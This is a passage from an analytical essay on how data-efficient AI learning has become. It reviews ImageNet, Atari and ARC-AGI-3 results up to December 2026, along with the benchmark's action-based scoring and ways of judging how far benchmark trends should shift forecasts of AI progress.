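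Researchers would struggle to test the platypus example fairly today, because a leading model has already trained on captioned pictures of platypuses and can recognise one without being shown another. A fair test needs objects that didn't exist, or that nobody had photographed, when training ended. A current model could probably learn to recognise an ordinary, distinctive object of this kind from one picture. The score of 64.2 percent with one label per ImageNet category doesn't prove this, since that network had also trained on unlabelled pictures of every category.

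The Kalamang experiments come closest to the translation milestone, but they used more material than a single document, and nobody has run the comparison with a team of experts that the milestone requires.

Results on the game milestones are mixed. EfficientZero V2, an agent from 2024, had a median score of 129 percent of the human level on the two-hour Atari test. But people still beat every deep-learning agent in the comparison on nine of the 26 games, mostly those where rewards were rare and the player had to explore. EfficientZero V2 learned each game from scratch, while the survey question about ten minutes of play allows training on other games. A newer benchmark is much closer to that question.

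### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's ARC benchmarks try to measure the learning of new tasks directly. The first two versions consist of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows only a few examples of a hidden rule, which the test-taker has to apply to a new grid, but a system can train on any number of similar puzzles beforehand. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winners of the 2025 competition used hundreds of thousands of generated examples to reach 24 percent on the second version. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that such training also inflated the scores of leading models. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 referred to the benchmark's usual numbering of colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

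ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells and, without instructions, has to work out what the controls do and how to win. The games avoid language, cultural symbols and similarities to existing games. Each has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed hope that the scoring would allow the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency.

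The score depends on the number of actions. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gives the formula for one level:

score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the system took and h is a human baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. The score does not penalize thinking between actions, and later levels count for more in a game's total. In the terms used for images, each action is an example, finishing the level is the threshold, and h/a is a data multiplier relative to people.

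The leading models failed almost completely at first. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both stayed below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores rose within months. The table gives scores in percent. The March figure comes from R&D World, a trade publication. The July and September figures come from TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

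| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The standard setup is better for comparing models, but the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing them with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move.

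With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. R&D World reports that it averaged 51.7 percent fewer moves per level, a data multiplier of about 2 relative to the median person. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model a step change in how efficiently AI learns new environments. The foundation said it was not claiming that the model was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

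Smaller systems have improved too. In the benchmark's offline competition, entrants had one graphics processor and nine hours. The first interim winner scored 1.21 percent on the hidden games, and the final winner scored 72.56 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard and is a fairly pure example of marginal efficiency. It did not update its parameters on the test games. It tried short sequences of actions, then saved to files the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and any reusable programs.

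The form in which a model receives a game can affect its score as much as how well it learns. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. When the level was a table of numbers, the model used up 200 to 300 actions without finishing. With a picture it needed 12 to 24 actions, and when it could also write programs it needed 6, compared with about 10 for a person. Banwait tried each form only once, but the difference is large enough that a low ARC-AGI-3 score can't be taken as a measure of learning alone.

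The benchmark also doesn't measure total efficiency, because the action count leaves out everything the model trained on before the game. Chollet's formula includes that training in the denominator. Developers may have trained on many generated games, as they apparently did with the earlier puzzles. The games take people about 20 minutes at most, so they don't test whether a system can keep learning a job for months. One recent result on the older puzzles is more relevant to total efficiency. According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

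### How a benchmark trend should change a forecast

An ImageNet trend is weak evidence about new tasks because researchers have spent over a decade learning what works on ImageNet. Their choices of distortions, learning rates and network designs reflect knowledge of its photographs, which a count of training images leaves out. Specialised methods for small image datasets mostly lost their advantage when Brigato and colleagues tuned a standard classifier on other datasets, and some of the best settings for small translation corpora stopped helping when researchers switched to the Transformer. A method that needs 15 times fewer ImageNet images than AlexNet may save much less data on a task that nobody has tuned it for.

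As a hypothetical example, suppose a forecaster sees a 50 percent chance that AI will soon learn most new jobs from a few examples. If a fast ImageNet trend has a 60 percent chance of appearing when that prediction is true and a 40 percent chance when it is false, seeing the trend should raise the forecast to 60 percent. An equally fast trend on a dozen new tasks, with no retuning, might have the same 60 percent chance of appearing when the prediction is true but only a 10 percent chance when it is false. Seeing that trend should raise the forecast to 86 percent.

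A fast trend should also be treated as weaker evidence about general intelligence if computation grew at the same time. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* predicts that most future savings in data will require more computation per example. Such savings would still be useful where examples are scarce, but they would depend on the supply of chips as well as on better ideas.

A slow trend should change a forecast very little, since progress on ImageNet already seems to have been fairly slow. The table shows how long various trends would take to close the gap in text if they applied to language and continued unchanged.

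| Halving time | Where it comes from | Years to close a 50,000-fold gap | Years to close a 500,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Language-model regression | 8 | 9 |
| 11 months | Atari, at DQN's score | 14 | 17 |
| 21 months | ImageNet, AlexNet to ResNet-200 | 27 | 33 |
| 28 months | Epoch's ImageNet coefficients | 36 | 44 |

A trend in one field may not apply to another, and the six-month figure may mostly reflect better data, so these aren't forecasts. The starting gap is just as uncertain, and the choice of what to count changes the answer more than the choice between the four trends. Counting a child's visual input in bits leaves no gap to close, and someone interested only in learning new games might say that AI has already closed it.

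A flat trend should push forecasts later mainly for work where examples are scarce and mistakes are expensive, such as robotics in unfamiliar places. It should hardly affect forecasts for programming or mathematics, where companies can generate more practice. Even where examples are scarce, a flat trend on ImageNet could miss progress in learning after training. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent between March and September 2026, a rise that ImageNet learning curves would not have predicted. Dwarkesh notes that the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. If that works, progress could speed up suddenly after years of a flat trend.
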